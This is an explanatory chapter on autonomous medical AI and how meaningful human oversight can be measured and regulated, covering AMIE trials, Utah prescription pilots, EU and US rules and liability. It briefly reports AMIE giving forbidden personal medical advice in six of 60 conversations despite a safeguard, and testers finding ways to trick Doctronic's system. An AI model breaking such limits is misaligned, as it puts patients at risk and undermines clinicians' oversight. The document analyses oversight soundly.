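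The program first asks about symptoms and medical history until it can list some possible diagnoses, then asks questions to tell them apart. Finally, it summarises what the patient has said, invites corrections, and explains that a doctor will read the conversation. A second program checks every message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains personal medical advice, making up to three attempts. Instructions alone would be a weak safeguard, because worried patients ask for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give them one.

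AMIE then writes a note covering the patient's account, any measurements, its assessment and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The doctor sees both next to the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis until the doctor has decided. The doctor need not be present during the conversation, so one doctor can review many patients' cases when time allows.

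To test this, Vedadi and colleagues had actors play patients in 60 invented cases. Each actor went through the same case with AMIE, with an early-career primary care doctor, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians followed the same rules as AMIE. More experienced doctors then reviewed the notes without knowing who had taken the history.

| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
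|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no personal medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Put the correct diagnosis first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, because clinicians do not normally take a history by text without discussing it with the patient. AMIE gave advice in six of the 60 conversations despite the second program, so a hospital could not assume the ban on advice would always hold.

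The experienced doctors' review added little to AMIE's diagnoses. Their edits improved diagnostic quality in four of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13, while their edits to the early-career doctors' notes improved it in 12. This fits the break-even condition for useful review, since AMIE had left fewer errors to correct. Independent raters approved of the reviewing doctor's decision in only half of AMIE's cases, usually objecting that the doctor had not edited the notes properly. The review took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But agreement from reviewers like these would be a weak basis for a hospital to let a system advance to the next stage.

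### AMIE in a real clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston primary care clinic, who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, in tentative terms, for them to discuss with their doctor. The safeguard was a human on the loop, a physician who watched each conversation on a shared screen and could interrupt it.

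The supervisor had to stop the conversation if someone was in immediate danger, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, if the exchange could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment until they had read all the transcripts.

No supervisor had to stop a conversation, but in three cases the supervisor spoke to the patient. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Nobody would have made these remarks if AMIE had been working alone, so the count of zero stops understates how useful the supervisors were.

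Eight weeks later, three physicians used the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments to establish the final diagnoses. AMIE's list had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Evaluators who did not know the source of each plan found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's clinicians in the quality of diagnoses or the safety of treatment plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value. The clinicians had the advantage of meeting the patient, and most of the clinicians who answered a survey could also read AMIE's transcript beforehand.

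The clinic had excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, but two people revealed an excluded problem during the chat because the reason recorded for their visit was not what they wanted to discuss. An autonomous service that selects patients by their stated complaint will encounter such people too. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the model with a faster one to reduce delays, so the clean record covers two systems, with about 50 patients each.

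### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a system makes a serious error in a share p of cases. The chance that n cases contain no such error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. If reviewers find no serious error in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is therefore about 3/n:

| Cases reviewed without a serious error | Upper limit on the error rate |
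|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 250 | about 1.2% |
| 500 | about 0.6% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

A hundred cases without a serious error, such as AMIE's, rule out only serious error rates above 3%. A hospital that will not accept more than one serious error in 1,000 cases has to review about 3,000 cases without finding one. If it finds one, it has to review about 4,700 cases in total to reach the same limit.

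This assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. It also assumes that future cases resemble the reviewed ones. A new version of the model or a new group of patients weakens the result, and after a major change the count should start again.

At Nolla, physicians approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients, then review prescriptions for the next 400 after they have gone out, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). If they found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 3% after the first phase and 0.6% after the second. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be far too high for a blood thinner.

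To advance, Nolla must also agree with the physicians in at least 95% of cases. That allows five disagreements in 100 cases, and each counts the same whether the physician preferred a slightly weaker cream or the patient should not have had the drug at all. Utah therefore also requires that the system not miss a single "hard stop", a patient it must refuse or pass to a physician, such as someone who is pregnant. But the first 100 patients may include very few such people. If four of them are pregnant, a system that misses half of all pregnant patients would still have about a 6% chance of catching all four. Developers can make this test much stronger by adding hundreds of invented patients who should trigger a stop.

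Once review falls to a 10% sample, reviewers still find common faults quickly, but not rare ones. Suppose an app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 100 at random. If one in 20 is wrong, they are almost certain to find an error in the first month. If one in 1,000 is seriously wrong, they have only about a 10% chance of finding one in any month and would need 30 months to check 3,000 prescriptions. By then, about 30 patients would have received a seriously wrong prescription.

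### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah's first medical pilot, run by the company Doctronic, began in January 2026. Its AI renews prescriptions for long-term conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the price as $4 per renewal. Under the plan, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%.

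The original rule required only 250 renewals in total, which could have been mostly for a few popular drugs, leaving almost no evidence about the rest. Under the revised rule, a record with no errors would put an upper limit of about 1.2% on the error rate for each group of drugs, although a rarely used drug within a group may still have hardly any cases.

Doctronic's proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic* (2026), cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. This is a concordance figure, like the ones IBM relied on for Watson. It also comes from a different task than deciding whether a patient should keep taking a drug, which depends on factors such as recent blood tests and new prescriptions from other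 doctors.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, a practitioner was still authorising every request. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with clinicians as moderate risk at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit to trick the system. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet. The absence of incidents is a good sign for the AI and its reviewers together, but it is little evidence of how the AI would perform without them.

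In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) is dated the following day. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the office refused, stating that Doctronic was "operating safely at the standard of care" and pointing to the physicians overseeing it. That answered the worry about the current phase, but the board also objected to what would follow. A renewal request gives a doctor a chance to notice that a drug no longer suits the patient.

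The state later removed flecainide and butalbital from Doctronic's list. Flecainide treats irregular heart rhythms and can be dangerous for people with certain heart disease. Butalbital is a barbiturate used for headaches and can cause dependence. The agreement's 12 months ran out in late October 2026, and the pilot can continue only if the office extends it.

Nolla's pilot started on 5 October 2026 and goes further, because its AI issues new prescriptions. Patients photograph their face from five angles and fill in a medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses among eight topical medicines. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Digital Trends reports Nolla's claim that clinicians approve more than 97% of its prescriptions and make only minor adjustments to the others. If that figure holds in Utah, Nolla will easily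 meet the requirement for agreement. Nolla met with the licensing board before the pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

On the same day, Utah announced agreements with August AI for renewing prescriptions and with Expect Fitness for pelvic floor exercises. Under both agreements, clinicians review the AI's work at first, and that review can be reduced only with written approval. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators. This reduces the office's dependence on the companies' own monthly reports.

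### Systems that already decide alone

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an autonomous diagnostic system that checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software advises either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. No doctor has to interpret the images. If the images are too poor, the software gives no result.

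Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). The software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance. All participants, including those the software cleared, were also supposed to have more detailed images taken and graded by specialists, so the researchers could count the cases the software missed.

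At those rates, if 240 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software misses about 31 of them. That would be alarming in an emergency department, but diabetic retinopathy usually develops slowly, and a second test a year later gives the software another chance to detect it. If its errors in the two years were unrelated, it would miss fewer than 2% of patients with the disease both times. The real figure is probably higher, since whatever hid the damage once may hide it again. The software also checks only for diabetic retinopathy, so a patient it clears could have another eye disease, such as glaucoma, that a specialist might have noticed.

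At a dermatology conference in the autumn of 2026, Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and colleagues presented results from two hospitals where an AI system assessed suspicious skin lesions. HealthDay (2026) reports that 8,391 patients went through this pathway. The system checked the quality of each image, then classified the lesion. It could discharge patients with benign lesions without a clinician's review, and a dermatologist assessed the high-risk cases remotely. Of the patients asked, 86% said they would accept an autonomous decision.

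The system classified 37% of patients at one hospital and 32% at the other as suitable for discharge. After exclusions, it discharged 31% and 25%. If these percentages apply to all 8,391 patients, the system alone decided to discharge about 2,100 to 2,600 people. Biopsy rates were 26–29%, compared with 43% in face-to-face care, although differences between the patients in each pathway may explain part of the gap. Thomas and colleagues estimated that the system saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time.

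The study found few missed cancers and no harm to patients "within available follow-up", but the strength of this evidence depends on how long and how complete that follow-up was. Even if dermatologists had re-examined 2,100 discharged patients and found no melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, that would have ruled out only miss rates above about one in 700. La Roche-Posay, a skincare brand, partly funded the study.

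### Finding the patients who should not have gone home

Discharged patients are the hardest group to audit, because nobody normally looks at them again. Suppose a skin cancer service assesses 10,000 people, and its AI discharges 3,000. Doctors find 300 melanomas among the other 7,000. The AI's sensitivity is 98% if it discharged six people with melanoma, and 83% if it discharged 60. In both cases, the service's records initially show 300 melanomas and no misses. A service that relies on its own records will therefore tend to learn about unnecessary referrals but not missed cancers.

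One remedy is to call back a random sample of discharged patients. If the service re-examines 300 of the 3,000, it can expect to find about six of the 60 missed melanomas, and it will almost certainly find at least one. If the system had missed only six melanomas in total, the service would have a 47% chance of finding any. Random re-checks are therefore a good way to detect a bad system, but they can't easily prove that a system is very good.

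The service needs a random sample to estimate the total number of misses. Calling back the patients with the least certain AI results may find more cancers per examination, but it will overlook cancers that the AI classified as benign with high confidence. The re-check also has to be better than the original test. A dermatologist who looks at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake, so the patient may need to come in.

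Cancer registries, which record diagnoses across a region or country, can cover every discharged patient. The service sends the registry a list of these patients and later learns which of them were diagnosed with cancer, even at another hospital. This costs little per patient and would eventually reveal most of the missed melanomas. But the results may take years, some patients move away, and many registries record the most common skin cancers incompletely. A melanoma diagnosed three years after discharge may also have developed during those years, so someone has to look at the original image again.

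A registry is the only practical way to detect very rare misses. In the German screening programme, radiologists found cancer in only about one in 7,700 of the mammograms that the software had tagged normal, so someone re-reading a random 3,000 of them would most likely find none. The Spanish trial of autonomous clearing avoided part of the problem by also giving every exam a standard double reading, but a service that did this permanently would save no work.

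### Noticing a change and stopping

Registries are too slow to protect patients from a fault that begins this month, so a service also needs to watch figures that are available immediately, such as the share of patients the system discharges, the share of images it rejects and the ages of the patients. If a system that normally discharges 30% of patients discharges 35% of 1,000 patients in one week, chance is an unlikely explanation. At a clinic with 100 patients a week, the same change could easily be due to chance. Such a change does not establish that the system is wrong, since the clinic might have received more harmless cases, but staff can use it to decide when to draw a fresh sample.

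Device makers also recall AI products. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 FDA-authorised devices and linked 60 to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall can mean a software correction rather than the product's removal. Either way, a hospital can find the patients the fault affected only if it knows which version decided each case.

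Permission should be as easy to withdraw as it was to grant. In Utah, the office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. Companies in the acne and exercise pilots must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours. Autonomous operation then pauses immediately, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. Removing flecainide and butalbital from Doctronic's list was a narrower response that left the rest of the service running.

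A return to full review works only if there are enough doctors to do it. Suppose a company used to have two physicians approve every prescription and now has one read a 10% sample. Returning to full review would immediately require 20 times as many reviews. The skin cancer researchers estimated that their system increased clinical capacity by 62%. If the hospitals used all of that to see more patients and then had to switch the system off, they would have no room for 38 of every 100 patients. The doctors who take over also need recent practice, since they may lose skill at work the system has been doing.

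A hospital can plan for this by letting the system handle only as many patients as its doctors could take over, perhaps with some delay. It could also permanently send a share of ordinary cases to doctors. That would keep them in practice and provide a comparison group for detecting drift, though it would reduce the savings from using the system. The skin cancer pathway already needs some doctors available for the 14% of patients who did not agree to an autonomous decision.

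### Licensing an AI like a doctor

Regulators have so far mostly treated medical AI as a device with a fixed purpose, such as finding retinopathy. An LLM that can discuss any symptom does not fit that model well. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) raised the possibility of licensing such systems instead. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel developed a version of this idea in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). Emanuel also co-wrote the JAMA article that predicted autonomous AI would outperform doctors who use AI, but in this paper he and his colleagues set conditions for allowing that autonomy.

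Bergman described the steps in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision, as newly qualified doctors do, with clinicians reviewing a set number of its cases. If it did well, it would get a licence for particular tasks in a particular setting. It might, for example, take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe. The licence would last one or two years, with continuous monitoring.

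The exam is the weakest of these requirements. A person who passes it can usually hold a conversation, notice distress and recognise a nonsensical question, but an LLM can pass without being as good at these things. *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*, a Washington Post article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, describes an Oxford study in which about 1,200 volunteers read medical scenarios and played the patient. Those who consulted chatbots identified a relevant condition only about 34% of the time, although the same chatbots did so about 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. The supervised period is a much better test, as long as regulators base the number of cases on the error rate they will accept. A few hundred cases would be enough for some tasks, but not for those in which one error in 1,000 is too many.

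A doctor also changes slowly after qualifying, while a company can replace a model overnight, as happened halfway through AMIE's clinic study. A licence renewed every two years would have to specify which updates require new supervised cases. Otherwise the system treating patients could soon differ from the one that was licensed.

Bergman and his colleagues want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by fees from developers. Its certificates would bind the states, but hospitals would still have to validate each system on their own patients. Bergman points to the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2021, it identified only a third of the patients who developed sepsis.

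The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, would leave licensing to the states. It distinguishes informational from autonomous services and sorts conditions into tiers by risk. It would also forbid regulations that protect the economic interests of human practitioners. This ban could stop doctors from blocking a useful competitor, but it could also help a company challenge a safety rule that requires a doctor. The institute's backer, Joe Lonsdale, is also a main funder of Certuma, which is developing an AI doctor.

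Wachter told The Washington Post that pilots such as Utah's would provide valuable data, but he also expects that people will at some point trust an AI too much and that "probably people will be killed". The risk may be greatest in the places that would benefit most from a licensed AI, such as Bergman's example of a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians. The centre would have to find clinicians elsewhere to review the AI's supervised cases, take over patients the AI could not handle, and keep the centre open if the AI lost its licence.

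## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Most current rules rely on a human reviewer, although a licence would let an AI treat patients without a doctor's approval. The European Union requires developers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. The United States exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if a clinician can independently review its recommendations. Neither sets a minimum time for a review or a minimum share of errors the reviewer must catch.

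### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the official text published by the European Commission, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Developers can build safeguards into the product, specify safeguards for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

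Paragraph 4 lists five things that the design must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples apply them to software that reads mammograms:

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it misses more cancers in dense breasts, and notice a sudden rise in recalls |
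| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Know that a "normal" tag may encourage a hasty look |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 9 is a probability or a rank |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Recall a woman whose exam the software tagged normal |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switch it off and go back to two human readers |

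A developer can meet most of these clauses by providing information and working controls. Clause (b) is harder to design for because it concerns the overseer's state of mind. A warning in the manual might make a radiologist aware of automation bias, but even long training did not stop doctors in Pakistan from following errors planted in ChatGPT's answers.

The article also does not specify how good the oversight has to be. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding levels: a person takes over when the system fails, a person detects the system's errors, or the person and system together do better than either alone. A working override button makes all three possible but does not ensure any of them.

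Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, read Article 14 as ruling out full automation of clinical decision support, but its wording seems less strict. People must be able to oversee the system and reverse its output, but there is no general requirement that a person approve each output before it takes effect. The article does require case-by-case confirmation when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. Article 14 has no such rule for a cancer diagnosis, so a human on the loop might be enough if regulators considered that proportionate to the risk.

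Hospitals have separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to believe it presents a risk. They must keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. In cancer screening, six months would be too short, because a missed tumour may be found two or three years later.

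None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them until 2 August 2028 for medical devices, which the Act classifies as high-risk through the EU's product safety laws. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the Act covers most medical AI because device law already requires an outside body to assess it. Some of the lowest-risk devices, which manufacturers can certify themselves, may fall outside the high-risk rules.

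Many systems will remain exempt even after August 2028. A product already on the market has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date, and the manufacturer can keep selling new copies of the unchanged model. This gives manufacturers a reason to put off major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

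The rules may change again before they apply. The Commission can now limit specific requirements of the Act where device law provides equivalent protection. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's health committee also wants to remove duplicate requirements and ensure that health institutions have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

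### Decision support under US law

In the United States, the possibility of human review helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program as a device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
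3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on the software.

Mammography software fails the first condition, no matter how carefully a radiologist checks its results. A chatbot that advises patients directly fails the third condition. A program that reads an emergency patient's written record and lists possible diagnoses for the doctor could meet all four.

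The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in guidance that binds neither the agency nor companies. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options. This gave developers a reason to add worse options. The revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), relaxed the rule. The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device requirements when software recommends a single option, as long as only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency calls this enforcement discretion and could reverse it without any change in the law.

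The revision kept the independent review condition. Developers should still describe the software's purpose, its inputs, the general logic of its method and the evidence that it works. Software for urgent decisions still counts as a medical device, because a clinician may not have time to examine the reasons for a recommendation.

This condition depends on what the developer intends and supplies, which may differ from what happens in a clinic. A program does not become a device just because a doctor accepts every recommendation unread. The trial of image explanations with a deliberately biased model also showed that information about how a model works does not ensure that doctors can judge it. Weak review has more serious consequences here than under the European rules, because the possibility of review can replace the FDA's assessment of the product, whereas Europe requires oversight in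 addition to an assessment.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, and many states require a doctor to be involved in such refusals. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of the news organisation ProPublica, described a program called PxDx at Cigna, a large insurer. The program compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. If a claim was for something not on the list, it went to a company doctor, who could sign off a whole batch of denials without opening the patients' files.

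Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Even two minutes per claim would have taken 10,000 hours.

Cigna disputed the report. It said that PxDx sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests, and that the denials did not deprive anyone of care because the review took place after treatment. However, a patient whose claim is denied after treatment can be left with the bill. Cigna also said that the program matched codes and did not use AI, which is a fair reason not to treat the case as evidence about learned systems. But the reason for involving a doctor was to decide whether a particular patient needed the test, and 1.2 seconds is too short for that, even if it may be long enough to confirm that two codes do not match.

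California's Senate Bill 1120, passed in 2024 and in effect since January 2025, governs how insurers use software to decide whether care is medically necessary. It covers AI, algorithms and other software tools, including programs that only match codes, and it also applies to reviews after treatment. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, can make that decision, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

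An insurer in California can let software approve claims by itself. The law requires a human reviewer where a mistake would make the patient lose treatment or money, but it sets no minimum time for the review. An insurer could give its doctors all the required records and still expect a decision within seconds, and an inspector would need data on how the doctors worked to detect this.

### The reviewer as cover for a flawed system

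The legal scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human review can do harm even when everyone follows the requirement. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that such policies can therefore legitimise tools that agencies should perhaps not use at all, because an agency can answer every criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before using it and show by experiment that the proposed oversight works.

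*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident even though the operator had little control. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to handle a situation for which automation had given them little practice. Much of the attention afterwards went to their mistakes.

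Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a medical version. A clinic buys an AI that outperforms its doctors, makes the doctors "controllers" of its output, and gives each of them more patients because checking takes less time than a full assessment. The doctors must decide so quickly that most will probably accept whatever the AI recommends. If a patient comes to harm, the record contains a doctor's approval, even though the clinic made careful review unlikely.

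*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) likewise objects that clinician review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. That burden is heavier when no regulator has assessed the software, which is often the case for risk scores that hospitals develop for their own emergency departments and for general-purpose chatbots in primary care.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises the work of Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan. Price argues that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate medical AI. Hospitals could test it locally instead, but smaller ones often lack the staff and rely on their clinicians. In the short term, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give reviewers narrow, clearly defined tasks, training and support. Later, he wants developers to test their systems with minimal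 oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples once these systems are in use. Regulators would then know how safe a system is if the doctor misses its errors.

In a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues describe human review as working more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection, according to the summary reproduced in *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026). They give three reasons: AI can amplify existing inequalities on a large scale, a single supposedly neutral reviewer may miss harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups, and clinicians work under constraints that prevent serious scrutiny. They propose that communities govern these tools and have the power to suspend them, and that the organisations that design and deploy the tools take on more of the liability. They also warn that rules which assume a clinician is always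 available are unrealistic in many poorer countries and might even increase the risk to patients there.

The inequality argument is strong because gaps between groups show up in totals, not in single cases. But not all review is "symbolic." German radiologists caught cancers in exams tagged normal, and a community board that examined the totals would not have found those women. The critics make a stronger case against treating a reviewer's presence as evidence of safety than against having reviewers.

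### Four conditions, and how to measure them

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary in which Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen name four things a reviewer needs for oversight to be meaningful: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. They want hospitals to plan for these from the purchase of a system until its retirement, instead of relying on each doctor's vigilance.

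A regulator would need better evidence than a hospital's own description of its arrangements. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart shows who is responsible for a decision but not whether that person could have changed it.

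Knowledge is the easiest of the four to certify, but it is also easy to certify wrongly. The Digital Omnibus has also weakened the AI Act's general duty on AI literacy, so that organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff have enough of it, but have to take measures to support its development. Attending a course is poor evidence of knowledge. A regulator could instead test reviewers on old cases, including some that expose the system's known weaknesses, and count both the errors they correct and the correct answers they wrongly change. The test has to include enough cases, because even a reviewer who catches 40 of 50 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 67% to 89% (the 95% confidence interval).

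Review time is easy to record if the software logs when a reviewer opens a case and when they approve it. An average can hide very short reviews, so the regulator should also look at the share of approvals that took less time than it takes to open the record. Reviewers can inflate the logged times by leaving a window open, so the regulator should check them against staffing figures. If a clinic's only doctor approves 60 outputs an hour, the average review cannot last longer than a minute, whatever the clinic's policy requires.

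No single minimum review time would suit every task. Fifteen seconds may be enough for a clear mammogram but would be far too little for a treatment plan. A regulator could set the minimum for each task by giving reviewers less and less time until they begin to miss planted errors they would otherwise catch.

A reviewer's authority to override the system depends on what happens to reviewers who use it. An inspector could compare how many steps it takes to accept an output and to reject one. If accepting takes one click but rejecting requires a written justification and a colleague's signature, busy doctors have a reason to accept. The override rate alone would not show whether reviewers have real authority, so the inspector could also find out how often managers reversed overrides, and ask staff anonymously whether anyone had suffered for disagreeing with the system.

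A regulator can test the ability to intervene more directly than any other condition. It can measure the share of reviews that finish before the output takes effect. It can also run a drill in which an inspector asks a reviewer to stop the system during an ordinary working day, then records how long this takes and whether patients still receive care. A hospital that could stop the software only by telephoning the manufacturer would fail the drill, even if its written policy gave every doctor the right to stop it.

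Hospitals may score better on the regulator's measures without reviewing any better, for instance if doctors learn to recognise the planted cases. Even when all four conditions are met, review may still not improve on the decisions of a very accurate AI, so the regulator also needs a sample of real overrides with known outcomes.

### Who is liable

A patient who sues a doctor usually has to show that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused harm. Bad advice from an AI does not excuse the doctor. Watson recommended bevacizumab for the invented patient with severe bleeding. If an oncologist had followed that recommendation with a real patient, the warning on the drug's label would have been strong evidence against the oncologist. A doctor who rejects correct advice can also be liable if a competent colleague would have acted on it. The patient's lawyer can then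 show the court a record of the AI warning that the doctor dismissed.

The hospital may share liability for its staff or for an unsafe workflow, and the manufacturer for a defective product. Giorgetti and colleagues worry that the doctor will still bear more than a fair share, partly shielding the other two. They call this a "liability sponge", a term borrowed from Elish and Tim Hwang. American law could allow this shielding, because courts often hold that the maker of a drug or device fulfils its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides for the patient. If courts apply this rule to medical AI, a required reviewer will help protect the manufacturer from some claims. The EU is moving in the other direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a patient injured by a defective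 AI system can claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence.

Liability also affects which AI answers doctors override. In an example from Toro-Tobon and colleagues, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To overrule the tool, the doctor has to document the reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool is right, the doctor may be liable for delaying a cancer diagnosis. Suppose 2 in 100 such nodules are cancerous. A doctor who overruled the tool every time would spare 98 patients an unnecessary biopsy and delay treatment for two. Either of those two might sue, and the other 98 are unlikely to credit the doctor for sparing them a biopsy.

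Liability can also lead doctors to overrule the AI. When the software calls an exam normal, a doctor who fears a lawsuit over a missed cancer has a reason to order more tests. In both situations, the law encourages the choice that is less likely to leave a disease undiagnosed, so it may reduce missed cancers but increase false alarms. The two radiologists who said they would follow up an aneurysm they did not believe was there were responding to the same pressure.

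Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the fear is realistic. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues described a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had also missed it. They were less likely to side with the patient when told how often such systems are wrong. The participants read written scenarios, whereas real jurors would hear from experts and discuss the case with each other. Still, a hospital that records every AI alert but not how many are false may leave its doctors without their best defence.

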